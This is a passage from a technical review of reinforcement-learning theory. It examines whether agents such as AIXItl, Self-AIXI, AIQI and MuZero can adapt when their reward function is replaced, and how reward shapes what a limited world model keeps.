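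AIXItl searches over complete agents instead. Each candidate program $p$ reads the history and outputs an action together with a number $w$, a claim about the total reward that $p$ would earn from that point on. AIXItl performs the action that comes with the highest claim. Since any program could output an enormous number, Hutter admits only programs for which there is a formal proof that, at every step $k$ and after every history,

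$$w_k^p \;\le\; \sum_{q} 2^{-\ell(q)}\,\bigl(r_k^{pq}+\dots+r_m^{pq}\bigr)$$

Here $q$ runs over the environment programs that match the history, $r_i^{pq}$ is the reward at step $i$ when $p$ interacts with $q$, and $m$ is the last step counted. The right-hand side is proportional to AIXI's expected reward, computed using $p$'s actions instead of the best possible actions.

Hutter (2000), in *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*, sets out the procedure:

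1. Before acting, AIXItl generates every string of length $l_P$, checks which of them are valid proofs of the inequality for some program, and keeps those programs.
2. It discards programs longer than $l$ bits. If a program gives no answer within $t$ steps, its claim for that turn counts as 0.
3. At each turn it runs all the remaining programs on the history and performs the action with the highest claim.

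The running time per turn is proportional to $2^l t$. With $l = 100$, there could be about $10^{30}$ programs to run before each action. The initial proof search takes even longer, because a proof about a program is usually much longer than the program.

Reward enters AIXItl through the percepts that the programs read and through the inequality that the proofs must establish. AIXItl never computes the universal mixture, which appears only in that inequality. A program that passes the proof search may contain a world model and a planner, or it may be a fixed rule that claims a low value. For example, a program that always goes right and always claims a value of 0 is easy to prove valid if rewards are never negative. AIXItl therefore has no separate parts in the sense of the first test. The specification separates the mixture from the reward, but the running agent only compares numbers that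 whole programs produce.

Hutter's theorem guarantees that AIXItl's claim is at least as high as that of any program within the limits that has a short enough proof, but this claim can differ from the reward that AIXItl collects. A program may choose excellent actions and still lose the vote because no short proof supports a high claim. AIXItl may also switch programs halfway through a strategy, and Hutter notes that it is hard to take over another player's chess game in the middle. In his December 2000 report, he states that AIXItl converges to AIXI as the limits grow, but in the later account he says only that he expects convergence "in some sense".

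Suppose a designer changes the reward function in the inequality so that the light gives reward and the lever does not. The old proofs concern the old reward, so AIXItl has to repeat the proof search. It can then run the newly admitted programs on the stored history. One of these may use the record of earlier switch presses to justify claiming a high value for going left, and AIXItl would then go left without any new experience of the room. So in principle the reward can be replaced even though AIXItl has no separate parts for prediction and reward, but replacing it takes an enormous amount of computation. If the designer changes only the rewards that arrive in the percepts, AIXItl has to learn about the change from experience, as ordinary AIXI does.

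### Self-AIXI: predicting one's own actions

AIXI plans from scratch at every step and throws the work away afterwards. Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, define an agent that saves this work by learning from its own past choices. Self-AIXI keeps AIXI's mixture $\xi$ over environments and adds a second mixture, $\zeta$, over policies. A policy gains weight in $\zeta$ when it assigns a high probability to the actions that Self-AIXI actually takes. The value of an action $a$ after a history $h$ is then

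$$Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h,a)=\sum_{\pi}\omega(\pi\mid h)\sum_{\nu}w(\nu\mid h)\,Q^{\pi}_{\nu}(h,a)$$

where $\omega$ and $w$ are the current weights of the policies $\pi$ and the environments $\nu$, and $Q^{\pi}_{\nu}$ is the expected return in $\nu$ from taking $a$ and following $\pi$ afterwards. Self-AIXI takes the action with the highest value. It optimises only the current action and relies on a forecast for the rest. Each choice is a small improvement on its forecast behaviour, and $\zeta$ learns to predict the improved behaviour.

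Suppose that under the old reward, Self-AIXI assigns a probability of 0.9 to pulling the lever once it is in the room. Going left is then worth 0.9, so it goes left. If the probability were 0.4, going left would be worth only 0.4, less than the 0.5 for going right, so Self-AIXI would go right and never find out that it would have pulled the lever. AIXI doesn't have this problem because it plans the step left and the pull together.

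Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, raises the same difficulty using the example of an agent that could swim to a better island but is not certain that it would swim after jumping in. Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI's expected performance converges to AIXI's, but their proof assumes a condition on how far the agent can fall short of the optimum after actions it seldom takes. They conjecture that the condition holds except in exotic cases. Wyeth objects that the condition "essentially assumes the conclusion", since it amounts to knowing that the agent will swim before it has ever jumped. He proposed a clearer theorem but later marked it as broken.

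In *A Model-Free Universal AI*, Kim and Lee (2026) repair this by having Self-AIXI take a random action with a small fixed probability, so that it sometimes tries an action it would not otherwise choose and observes what it does next. They prove that, with this change, its value eventually stays within a small margin of the optimum, and the size of that margin depends on how often it acts at random. Catt and colleagues also tested an approximation of Self-AIXI that uses context tree weighting and Monte Carlo search. It outperformed an AIXI approximation in three environments and equalled it in two.

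Self-AIXI still has an explicit environment model, so a designer can apply a new reward to the futures that $\xi$ predicts. But $\zeta$, its model of its own actions, learned from actions chosen for the old reward. If $\zeta$ assigns probability 0.95 to pulling the lever and 0.05 to pressing the switch, going left is worth only 0.05 under the new reward, and Self-AIXI goes right. Yet if someone placed it in the room, it would press the switch at once. It lacks experience of its own behaviour under the new goal, although it has enough experience of the room. Resetting $\zeta$ to its initial weights would remove the old habit, but also everything useful that $\zeta$ had learned about later decisions.

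### One prediction for agent and world

Self-AIXI uses percepts to update its beliefs about the world and its own actions to update its beliefs about itself. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) combines the two sets of beliefs. The paper's agents hold beliefs over *universes*, each of which describes an agent and its environment together, and predict actions and percepts with a single mixture. An agent's own action then counts as evidence about the rest of the world, including other agents that resemble it.

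In the twin prisoner's dilemma, two copies of an agent each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each copy earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. An agent will defect if it treats its choice as independent of its twin's. The agent that Meulemans and colleagues describe takes its own choice as evidence of what the twin will do, so it cooperates.

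In such an agent, reward also influences beliefs about the world, because it shapes the agent's choices and the agent treats those choices as evidence. Suppose a designer replaces the reward of one twin and leaves the other's alone. The agent's history still supports the belief that the two act alike, although their goals now differ. A planner that used the old mixture to pursue the new reward would rely partly on this outdated belief until new percepts corrected it.

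Wyeth argues that joint and separate predictions differ less than they appear to if the mixtures are broad enough. His argument uses a *reflective oracle*, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it. With this oracle, the joint mixture and the product of the separate mixtures each give every history at least a fixed fraction of the probability the other gives it. Either agent can therefore learn what the other assumes. Wyeth describes the difference as essentially one of inductive bias, meaning which hypotheses the agent favours before it has much evidence.

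### AIQI: predicting the return

AIQI (Universal AI with Q-Induction) predicts the return that will follow each available action and usually takes the action with the highest prediction. It has no environment mixture. Kim and Lee describe it as the first model-free agent proved to be near-optimal in general environments. Researchers had repeatedly listed finding such an agent as an open problem.

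Rewards lie between 0 and 1. AIQI adds up discounted rewards over $H$ steps and rounds the result down to a multiple of $1/M$:

$$R_{t,H}=(1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{H-1}\gamma^{k}r_{t+k},\qquad z_t=\frac{\lfloor M R_{t,H}\rfloor}{M}$$

The factor $1-\gamma$ keeps the return between 0 and 1. For example, with $\gamma=0.5$ and $H=3$, the rewards 0, 1, 0 give a return of 0.25, which rounds to 0.2 if $M=10$. Rounding leaves a finite set of possible returns to predict.

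AIQI learns by inserting past returns into the history and predicting the next one. It cannot insert a return at every step, because a return over $H$ steps is known only after all $H$ rewards have arrived. Kim and Lee therefore insert one every $N$ steps, with $N$ at least as large as $H$. With $H=N=3$, the end of the sequence at step 10 is

$$\dots\,a_7\,z_7\,e_7\,a_8\,e_8\,a_9\,e_9\,a_{10}\;\rightarrow\;z_{10}$$

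The return $z_7$ depends on the rewards at steps 7, 8 and 9, all of which the agent has received. At step 11 AIQI uses a different sequence, with returns at steps 2, 5 and 8. It needs $N$ such sequences and a separate predictor for each.

Each predictor is a Bayesian mixture over many candidate return-predictors, which gain or lose weight only according to how well they predict returns. Observations and actions serve as context, but AIQI never scores a candidate on how well it predicts them. If $\psi$ is the mixture in use at the current step, the value of an action is

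$$\hat Q(h,a)=\sum_{z} z\;\psi(z\mid h,a)$$

AIQI takes the highest-value action, except that with a small probability $\tau$ it picks a random action. It does not plan or simulate future percepts.

AIQI learns to predict only the return, so it has neither separate parts nor separate training for prediction and reward. "Model-free" describes what AIQI learns to output; a candidate return-predictor could still simulate the environment internally and work out the return from the simulation.

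### The optimality theorem and the grain of truth

For any margin $\varepsilon$, Kim and Lee show how to choose AIQI's settings so that, with probability 1,

$$\limsup_{t\to\infty}\;\bigl[V^{*}_{\nu}(h_{<t})-V^{\hat\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t})\bigr]\le\varepsilon$$

where $\nu$ is the true environment, $\hat\pi$ is AIQI's policy, $h_{<t}$ is the history before step $t$, and $V^*_\nu$ is the highest value any policy could achieve from that point. In words, the amount by which AIQI falls short of the best policy eventually stays at or below $\varepsilon$, apart from excesses that shrink to nothing.

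The proof first shows that AIQI's predicted returns converge to the true ones. AIQI then chooses nearly the best action, given how it will behave afterwards. The last step extends this to long-run performance by showing that AIQI's shortfall at one step is at most $\gamma$ times an expected shortfall at the next step, plus the small loss from the current choice. Applying this bound repeatedly makes the contribution of the distant future negligible. AIQI must sometimes act at random, because its predictions also have to be accurate for actions it would otherwise avoid.

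The theorem requires a *grain of truth*, meaning that each mixture must include the true distribution of returns among its candidates. AIXI's mixture only needs to contain the true environment. But AIQI's returns also depend on its own later actions, which depend on its mixtures, so the candidates must include one that correctly predicts the behavior of an agent that uses those same mixtures. Kim and Lee meet this condition, which is standard in the theory, with a reflective oracle. No computer can supply one, so AIQI is as much an ideal as AIXI.

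In one respect the guarantee is stronger than AIXI's. Tor Lattimore and Hutter showed that no deterministic policy, including AIXI, meets this criterion for a margin below 1/4 in general environments. AIQI meets it by continuing to take some actions at random. But the criterion compares AIQI only with what is still achievable from its current situation. An agent that has broken the lever beyond repair counts as optimal if it does as well as anyone could without a lever. Catt and colleagues consider related criteria too strong, citing a result that agents satisfying them are certain to die. If one of two actions is always fatal and $\tau$ is 0.001, AIQI's random choices alone select it about once every 2,000 steps.

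### Old returns and new rewards

AIQI can also lack a property called *self-optimising*. A policy is self-optimising if its value converges to the optimum even when it learns from a history that another policy generated. Hutter had proved that AIXI is self-optimising whenever any policy is. Kim and Lee use an example to prove that this does not hold for AIQI.

Each episode lasts two steps. Playing action 1 twice earns a reward of 1, playing action 1 and then something else earns nothing, and starting with any other action earns 0.2. After opening with action 1, the old policy repeats it only 10% of the time, so in its history that opening earns 0.1 on average, less than the 0.2 from any other. AIQI learns these averages correctly and opens with a different action. AIXI learns the rules of the episode from the same history and plays action 1 twice.

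AIQI is in a similar position with its own past data when the reward changes. If the designer defines the new reward on percepts, a program can recompute every return from the stored history and retrain the mixtures without new experience. But the recomputed returns still reflect the actions AIQI chose while pursuing the old reward. In the lever world with $\tau=0.01$, AIQI pressed the switch on about 5 of its last 1,000 visits to the room. Ignoring discounting, the recomputed value of going left is about 0.005, so AIQI goes right. If someone placed it in the room, it would press the switch, because those earlier presses now have a return of 1.

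AIQI would correct the value of going left only after more visits to the room. A predictor that simply averaged past returns would need about 1,000 new visits to raise the value to 0.5, and AIQI would randomly choose left only about once every 200 times it was at the start. The full mixture could adapt sooner if a candidate detected from the context that the agent's behaviour had changed. AIQI can also still recover in the limit, since its theorem concerns only what eventually happens. But it can fail the test of a replaceable reward even with a perfect record of the past.

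AIQI fails because it uses complete returns, which not all model-free agents do. A Q-learner retrained on the same relabelled history, like the one with the replay buffer in the original lever world, would go left. It can combine a step from one visit with a press from another, whereas AIQI's returns include only what followed within the same stretch of history.

### AIQI-CTW

Kim and Lee also built a computable version, AIQI-CTW, which predicts returns with context tree weighting. It updates its trees only on the bits that encode returns, so unlike the trees in MC-AIXI-CTW, they never learn to predict observations.

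Kim and Lee compared the two agents on biased rock-paper-scissors, Kuhn poker and the 4×4 grid, with eight runs of each. AIQI-CTW did better for the same computing time in all three. It spends much less time on each action because it does not search. MC-AIXI-CTW had 200 simulations per action in the two games and 40 in the grid. In rock-paper-scissors and the grid, that is less than a tenth of what Veness and colleagues had used for near-optimal play. AIQI-CTW also had 100,000 steps of experience, while MC-AIXI-CTW had 10,000. Kim and Lee acknowledge that MC-AIXI-CTW can play optimally with orders of magnitude more computation. The experiments show that predicting returns can take less computing time than planning on small tasks, but they did not include a change of reward.

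### Limit theorems and finite agents

These experiments used settings far from those in the theorem. AIQI-CTW used 9 to 13 return levels and set $N=H$, with $H$ between 2 and 12. For a discount of 0.9 and a margin of 0.1, the theorem requires $H=66$, at least 1,000 return levels, $N$ of at least 104, and a random action at most once in 1,000 steps. With $N=104$, each of the 104 mixtures would receive a new return once every 104 steps, or about 9,600 times in a million steps.

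With these settings and two available actions, the proof also guarantees the margin only once the error in the predicted distribution of returns is below about $10^{-129}$. The threshold is this low because the proof covers sequences of 39 actions that AIQI might take only by chance, with a probability as low as 0.0005 per action. AIQI could perform well long before its predictions are that accurate, but the theorem doesn't give a time by which it is guaranteed to.

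The theorems for Self-AIXI and AIQI show that near-optimal behaviour in the long run is possible without AIXI's planner and, for AIQI, without an explicit environment model. But they only describe behaviour in the limit, so an agent could act badly for the first billion steps, or for a billion steps after a change of reward, and still satisfy them. They therefore cannot establish whether a real agent would handle a new reward well in the time available.

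These variants also provide little evidence about what a finite agent will represent. Unlike an agent with limited memory, a universal mixture never has to give up one kind of knowledge to make room for another, because it can keep every candidate that has not been ruled out, however complicated.

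## Theory: why a limited agent's model may depend on its reward

An agent with limited memory has to leave something out of its world model, and the best thing to leave out depends on its reward. For example, a world might have two features, A and B, each of which is either 0 or 1. At every step, A keeps its value with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.95, independently of each other. The agent sees both features but can remember only one of them when it predicts the next values.

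If the designer wants accurate forecasts, the agent should remember B. Without memory, each feature is as unpredictable as a fair coin, which means one bit of prediction error per step. Remembering B reduces the error by 0.71 bits per step, compared with only 0.03 for A.

Suppose the agent earns a reward of 1 each time it correctly guesses the next value of A. A model chosen for its forecasts keeps B, so the agent can only guess A at random and earns 0.5 per step. With a model chosen for reward, which keeps A, the agent earns 0.6. If the agent is later rewarded for guessing B instead, it earns 0.95 with the first model but 0.5 with the second, which has no record of B.

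A designer could also train one model on both features and count errors about A more heavily because the reward depends on A. The saving from B is about 25 times the saving from A, so the model would keep A only if errors about A counted more than about 25 times as much as errors about B.

### Value equivalence

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, define what a model has to get right if its only use is to calculate values. Their definition uses the Bellman operator, which performs one step of that calculation. For a policy $\pi$ and any function $v$ that gives each situation a number, the operator returns

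$$\mathcal{T}_\pi[v](s)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[\,r(s,a)+\gamma\,v(s')\,\bigr]$$

where $\pi$ chooses the action $a$, $s'$ is the situation that follows, and $\gamma$ is the discount. In words, it adds the immediate reward to the discounted number for the next situation and takes the average. A planner that applies the operator again and again, starting from any $v$, converges on the value function of $\pi$.

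A learned model has its own operator, $\tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi$, which uses the model's rewards and transitions in place of the true ones. The designer chooses which policies, $\Pi$, and which functions, $\mathcal{V}$, the model has to handle. The model is *value equivalent* to the environment for that choice if

$$\tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi v=\mathcal{T}_\pi v\quad\text{for every }\pi\in\Pi\text{ and every }v\in\mathcal{V}$$

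The model can be wrong about everything else. In the two-feature world with a reward for guessing A, a model could treat B as a fair coin and still pass for every policy and every function that depends only on A. It would fail if $\mathcal{V}$ also included the function that equals B, because when B is 1, the true average of B at the next step is 0.95, while the model's average is 0.5.

More models pass when the test covers fewer policies and functions. The two-feature world has four situations and two possible guesses, so a general table of transition probabilities has 24 free numbers. Grimm and colleagues prove a formula which implies that matching every function that depends only on A still leaves up to 16 of them free. If the model has to match all functions for all policies, none of the numbers are free, and only the true transitions pass.

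*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) points out that "prediction" in reinforcement learning usually means estimating a policy's expected return, not forecasting observations. A value-equivalent model can estimate expected return perfectly even if it forecasts observations poorly.

Grimm and colleagues also prove that maximum likelihood, the usual training method, can miss a value-equivalent model even when one is available. It picks the model that gives the observed transitions the highest probability. If the only candidates are a model that stores A and one that stores B, it picks the B model, even though the A model is exact for every function of A.

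They compared the two approaches on three small tasks, which were moving through four connected rooms, catching a falling object, and balancing a pole on a cart. All the data came from an agent acting at random, so reward did not affect what the agent encountered. The models trained for value equivalence generally led to better policies. When the models had to match real value functions, this advantage was largest for those with the least capacity. The experiments did not test the models on a new reward.

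Value equivalence does not always tie a model to one reward, because the designer chooses $\mathcal{V}$. In some of the experiments, $\mathcal{V}$ contained the value functions of random policies, which depend on the task's reward. In others, it contained functions the agent could represent, whatever the reward. If an agent estimates values as weighted sums of fixed features, a model that correctly predicts each feature's average next value is as good for that agent as the true one. A designer could then replace the reward and keep the transitions. The agent might still do badly if its features could not express the new values, but a better world model would not help it.

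### Matching only real value functions

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, relax the requirement by asking only that the model give the right value function for each policy:

$$\tilde v_\pi=v_\pi\quad\text{for every }\pi\in\Pi$$

The designer now has to choose only the set of policies, $\Pi$. Even when $\Pi$ contains every policy, several models can meet this condition, and the best policy in any of them is also the best policy in the environment. Grimm and colleagues argue that MuZero's training approximately optimizes for this kind of equivalence.

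The result about best policies applies only to the original reward. Suppose each episode of the lever world ends with a lamp that glows blue if the agent pulled the lever and red if it went right. No reward depends on the lamp and nothing follows it, so its colour doesn't affect the value of any policy. A model with the two colours swapped is therefore properly value equivalent for every policy, and a planner using it still finds the best policy, which is to go left and pull the lever. If a designer then rewards only a blue lamp, the planner goes right and gets a red lamp and no reward.

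Matching every policy can also require detail that the best policy never uses. In the two-feature world, one policy guesses that A will stay the same when B is 1 and change when B is 0. Starting from B at 1, this policy earns an average of 1.19 over two steps, but a model that treats B as a coin flip predicts 1.10. The model is wrong about this policy even though the best policy ignores B. Grimm and colleagues explain that a designer without further information cannot safely drop even one deterministic policy from the set, because it might be the only optimal one.

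### Choosing a state by the length of a code

Hutter (2009), in *Feature Reinforcement Learning*, had earlier proposed letting reward help choose what an agent remembers. He presented the method as a scaled-down, practical version of AIXI. AIXI's predictor has to account for every observation, whereas this agent models only the observations that matter for reward. Hutter's example is a robot with a camera. Small details in an image are irrelevant when the robot drives a car, but they matter when it buys a painting and has to tell an original from a copy.

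The agent uses a map $\Phi$ to reduce its history to a state at each step, and gives each candidate map a cost in bits:

$$\mathrm{Cost}(\Phi)=\mathrm{CL}(\text{states}\mid\text{actions})+\mathrm{CL}(\text{rewards}\mid\text{states, actions})+\mathrm{CL}(\Phi)$$

CL stands for code length, the number of bits needed to write something in an efficient code. Predictable sequences have short codes. The rewards look random and take many bits if the state records too little, but the states take many bits if it records too much. The observations do not appear in the cost.

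Hutter tries this on a world where each observation is a coin flip and the reward depends on the last two flips. After 1,000 steps, his formulas give a code length of about 2,015 bits for a state that records no flips, 2,036 for one flip, 1,096 for two and 1,279 for three. The two-flip state has the shortest code, so the agent keeps exactly the two flips that determine the reward.

The same calculation for the two-feature world, with random guesses and a reward for guessing A, gives these costs per step over a long history:

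| The state records | Bits for states | Bits for rewards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A | 0.97 | 0 | 0.97 |
| B | 0.29 | 1 | 1.29 |
| A and B | 1.26 | 0 | 1.26 |

The agent keeps A, though this saves only 0.03 bits per step. It takes more than a thousand steps for the saving to outweigh the bits needed to store the extra probabilities. If the reward moves to B, the state that records B uses the fewest bits, at 0.29.

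Hutter recognised that this cost function probably penalises large state spaces too heavily, the weakness that Yang-Zhao and colleagues later illustrated. He proposed a second cost function that averages over possible state sequences and counts only the bits needed to encode the rewards, the model's probabilities and the map. *Feature Reinforcement Learning In Practice* (2011), a follow-up, again evaluates a map by how well the resulting model predicts rewards.

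### How many bits of the world to keep

Value equivalence and Hutter's code lengths help choose between models, but neither gives the best performance possible with a fixed amount of memory. Arumugam and Van Roy (2022), in *Deciding What to Model*, address this with rate-distortion theory, the mathematics of compression that loses some detail. Their agent is uncertain about the true environment $M$ and aims to learn a simplified version $\tilde M$. The *rate* is the number of bits of information that $\tilde M$ keeps about $M$. The *distortion* $d$ is the square of the largest gap between their Bellman updates. The fewest bits that keep the average distortion at or below $D$ are

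$$\mathcal{R}(D)=\inf_{\tilde M}\;\bigl\{\,I(M;\tilde M)\;:\;\mathbb{E}[d(M,\tilde M)]\le D\,\bigr\}$$

Arumugam and Van Roy prove that this number can only fall or stay the same when the model has to match fewer policies and functions. They also bound the total reward that the agent loses, compared with the best policy, over $K$ episodes of $H$ steps each. If the agent can hold $R$ bits, the expected loss is at most

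$$\sqrt{\bar\Gamma K R}+2KH\sqrt{D(R)}$$

where $D(R)$ is the smallest distortion possible with $R$ bits, and $\bar\Gamma$ limits how much reward the agent gives up for the information it gains. The first term is the cost of learning the simplified world, and the second is the lasting cost of the simplification. More capacity raises the first and lowers the second. The bound relies on a finite $\bar\Gamma$, which Arumugam and Van Roy assume without proof. They also leave open how to run their algorithm on large problems.

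In one of their examples, each action plays $N$ separate games at once, and the reward in game $n$ is at most $1/n$. With 1,000 games, the first 100 account for 69% of the maximum total reward, so an agent that can learn only 100 games should learn those. If a new reward reversed the order of these limits, those games would account for only 1.4%.

The model can be compressed further if the distortion measures only errors in the optimal action values, which are the returns each action would bring if the agent acted optimally afterwards. Arumugam and Van Roy show that the most compressed model with no distortion then contains no information about the environment beyond those values. The bound on lost reward also grows more slowly, with the square root of the number of situations instead of the number itself.

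Such a model may be no more useful for a new reward than a Q-learner's table. In the original lever world, the optimal action values are 1 for going left, 0.5 for going right and 1 for pulling the lever. A model in which going left immediately gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode has the same three values. If an experimenter sets the lever's reward to 0 in that model, the planner still goes left, as the Q-learner did, because the model no longer includes the fact that the reward for going left came from the lever.

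### The price of preparing for every reward

An agent can prepare for any reward by learning the whole world first, but this takes more data than preparing for one. Jin, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2020) calculate how much more in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent first explores without any reward. It then receives a reward function and must find a policy within $\epsilon$ of the best using only the data it has collected. This is a mathematical version of the test for a replaceable reward.

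Their algorithm has four steps:

1. For each situation and each step of the episode, the agent sets itself a reward for being in that situation at that step, and learns policies that get there.
2. It collects data by following these policies, chosen at random.
3. It estimates the transition probabilities from the data.
4. It plans with these probabilities for whatever reward it receives.

The agent can ignore situations that no policy is likely to reach, because they hardly affect the return. It can then use the same data for any number of rewards, even if an opponent chooses the rewards.

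The table shows how the number of episodes grows in a world with $S$ situations, $A$ actions and $H$ steps per episode, leaving out constants, logarithms and smaller terms.

| Task | Episodes |
|---|---|
| One known reward | $SAH^2/\epsilon^2$ |
| Every possible reward, minimum for any algorithm | $S^2AH^2/\epsilon^2$ |
| Every possible reward, Jin and colleagues' algorithm | $S^2AH^5/\epsilon^2$ |

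Preparing for every possible reward therefore takes at least $S$ times as much experience, or roughly a thousand times as much in a world with a thousand situations. In the proof of this minimum, the extra factor comes from situations where each action leads to one of many end states with nearly equal probabilities. An agent that knows the reward for each end state needs to estimate only one average per action, but if any end state might turn out to be the valuable one, the agent has to learn the probabilities of all of them.

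Memory use grows in a similar way. With 1,000 situations and four actions, a table of action values has 4,000 entries, while a full table of transition probabilities has 4,000,000.

### Larger memories and longer lists of rewards

Preparing for a limited list of rewards takes much less data than preparing for all of them. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes an algorithm by Zhang and colleagues for $N$ rewards, whose data requirement grows with $S$ rather than $S^2$, and with only the logarithm of $N$. Going from a thousand rewards to a million would roughly double the requirement. The extra factor of $S$ returns only when the list grows to around $2^S$ rewards, because the logarithm of $2^S$ is proportional to $S$.

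Uncertainty about the future reward also changes what a limited agent should remember. In the two-feature world, suppose the designer must choose what the agent remembers before learning whether the reward will be for guessing A or B. If the two rewards are equally likely, remembering A earns 0.55 per step on average and remembering B earns 0.725. Remembering A is better only if the probability that the reward will be for guessing A is above about 82%.

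If the model has room for both features, the agent no longer has to choose between them. It earns 0.6 per step when the reward is for A and 0.95 when it is for B, and a model trained to forecast observations would learn both features. The main reply to the argument from limited capacity is that more capacity removes the need to choose. Experiments by Grimm and colleagues are consistent with this reply, because value equivalence was especially useful when the model was tightly limited.

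But a model trained only for reward may not use spare capacity to learn B. If the agent can represent the true model, that model belongs to every set of value-equivalent models, so value-equivalence training never penalises the agent for modelling B correctly. However, modelling B correctly does not lower the loss either if the reward and the functions in $\mathcal{V}$ depend only on A. The agent would need another reason to learn B, such as a loss that includes observations or a wider range of rewards.

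### From adequate models to trained networks

The value-equivalence theorems describe which models are good enough for planning, but not which of them a neural network will learn. Training adjusts a network's weights in small steps and does not search for the model with the fewest bits. A network also has no obvious equivalent of the capacity $R$, because its number of weights does not measure how much information about the world it holds.

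As the policy improves during training, its value estimates change, so the model may have to match many different functions. Grimm and colleagues expect a model to specialise eventually if these functions settle into a narrow set, but they do not show how much of its earlier learning would remain. Their theory also assumes that the agent already has a suitable description of its situation, while many networks have to learn that description from images at the same time as the model. Jin and colleagues prove their bounds only for worlds small enough to list in a table, and leave learned approximations for later work.

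In the two-feature world, an engineer could train two networks, each with a hundred memory units, only to earn the reward for guessing A. One might erase B at every step, and the other might keep B in units that its guesses do not use. Both would earn 0.6 per step, so the engineer could tell them apart only by looking for B in their memory units or by measuring how quickly each adapts when the reward moves to B.

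## MuZero and Dreamer: what trains each part

MuZero and Dreamer both use neural networks as world models, but train them on different targets. MuZero's model learns to predict rewards, values and the actions its search selects. Dreamer's model learns to predict rewards and to reconstruct the images the agent sees, each of which contains thousands of numbers, while a reward is a single number.

Neural networks learn from *gradients*, which measure how a small change to each weight would change the loss. For each batch of examples, training computes the gradient and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The gradient of an error passes backwards from an output through every part of the network that fed that output. One can therefore check whether reward shapes a world model by listing the outputs that have a loss and following each gradient back.

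### MuZero's three networks

Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, introduced MuZero as a successor to AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman play in Go, chess and shogi using a simulator of the rules. MuZero has to learn a substitute for the simulator. It uses three networks:

- The *representation network* $h$ turns recent observations into a hidden state $s^0$, a block of numbers with no fixed meaning. In Atari video games it reads the last 32 frames and the actions that led to them.
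- The *dynamics network* $g$ takes a hidden state and an action, and returns the next hidden state and the reward for that action.
- The *prediction network* $f$ takes a hidden state and returns a policy $p$, which gives each action a probability, and a value $v$.

Training uses stretches of stored play. The representation network computes $s^0$ from the observations up to some step $t$. The dynamics network then runs five times, using the actions that the agent actually took, which gives six hidden states in all. The loss adds up the prediction errors at each of them:

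$$l_t(\theta)=\sum_{k=0}^{5}\Bigl[l^r(u_{t+k},r^k)+l^v(z_{t+k},v^k)+l^p(\pi_{t+k},p^k)\Bigr]+c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

Here $u$ is the observed reward, $z$ is an estimate of the return, and $\pi$ is the share of the agent's search that went to each action. The last term keeps the weights $\theta$ small. In Atari, $z$ is the discounted sum of the next ten rewards plus the search's estimate of the return after that. In board games, $z$ is the final result, scored as 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.

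No term in the loss compares anything with an observation, so the networks never have to predict the images that came after step $t$, even though those images are stored. The loss also does not require the hidden state that $g$ predicts for the next step to resemble the one that $h$ would compute from the next image. Any hidden state is acceptable if it leads to good predictions of reward, value and policy.

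Gradients from all three kinds of error flow back through $f$ and $g$ into $h$, so reward shapes every network. In Go, chess and shogi, Schrittwieser and colleagues leave out the reward term because these games give no reward before the end. MuZero therefore learned its model of Go from who won each game and which moves the search preferred. That was enough for it to play slightly better than AlphaZero.

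The search favors moves based on their predicted rewards and values, so most of what the networks learn from the policy target also comes from reward. The exception is which moves are legal. The networks learn this from the policy target because, at the first move of each search, MuZero receives the list of legal moves and considers no others.

This kind of training gives a network little to learn from when rewards are rare. If an agent never found a reward in some game, its reward and value targets would all be 0, and a network that output 0 for every screen would fit them perfectly. Only the policy network's output would then lead the search to favor one action over another. Something like this may have happened in Montezuma's Revenge, where MuZero's average score was 0. A player of that Atari game must do many things right before scoring.

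### What MuZero's search can correct

MuZero plans before every move, so changing its reward predictions could change its behaviour immediately. The size of the change depends on the policy and value estimates, which MuZero learned under the old reward.

Each simulated future starts from the current hidden state and repeatedly takes the action with the highest score

$$\bar Q(s,a)+C\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

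where $\bar Q$ is the average return found so far for the action, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, $P$ is the probability that the policy network gives it, and $N$ counts visits. $C$ hardly varies, rising from 1.25 to 1.29 over 800 simulations. When a simulation reaches an action that the search has not yet tried, the dynamics network supplies a reward and a new hidden state, and the prediction network supplies a value for that state. The search adds the value to the rewards along the path and updates the averages.

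MuZero's search relies on its policy network to choose which actions to try and on its value estimates for rewards beyond the last simulated step. MC-AIXI-CTW's planner instead tries every action and finishes each simulation with random actions.

The lever room with the light switch shows how an old policy can keep the search from finding a new reward. Suppose an engineer retrains only MuZero's reward output, so that it correctly gives 1 for turning on the light and 0 for pulling the lever. The policy network still gives pulling a probability of 0.99 and pressing the switch 0.01. Pulling now returns nothing and the search has not tried pressing, so both averages are 0. The second term of the score therefore decides, and the search keeps choosing to pull until $0.99/(1+N)$ falls below 0.01, which takes about 100 simulations. In Atari games, MuZero runs 50 simulations per move, so without added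 exploration noise it would never try the switch and would go on pulling the lever. In board games it runs 800, so it would discover the light's reward after about 100 and spend nearly all the rest on the switch.

The old value estimates matter for more distant rewards. Each simulation adds one hidden state to the search tree, so a search with 50 simulations reaches at most 50 moves ahead, and usually far fewer. If a lever that no longer gives reward is beyond that range, every simulation ends in a value estimate learned when the lever still produced it.

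Schrittwieser and colleagues found that MuZero played Atari well even with a single simulation, which amounts to following the policy network alone. Longer searches improved its Atari scores slightly, up to about 100 simulations. In Go, longer searches kept improving its play, even at a hundred times the search time used in training. The policy network therefore accounts for much of MuZero's behavior in Atari, and that network changes only with further training.

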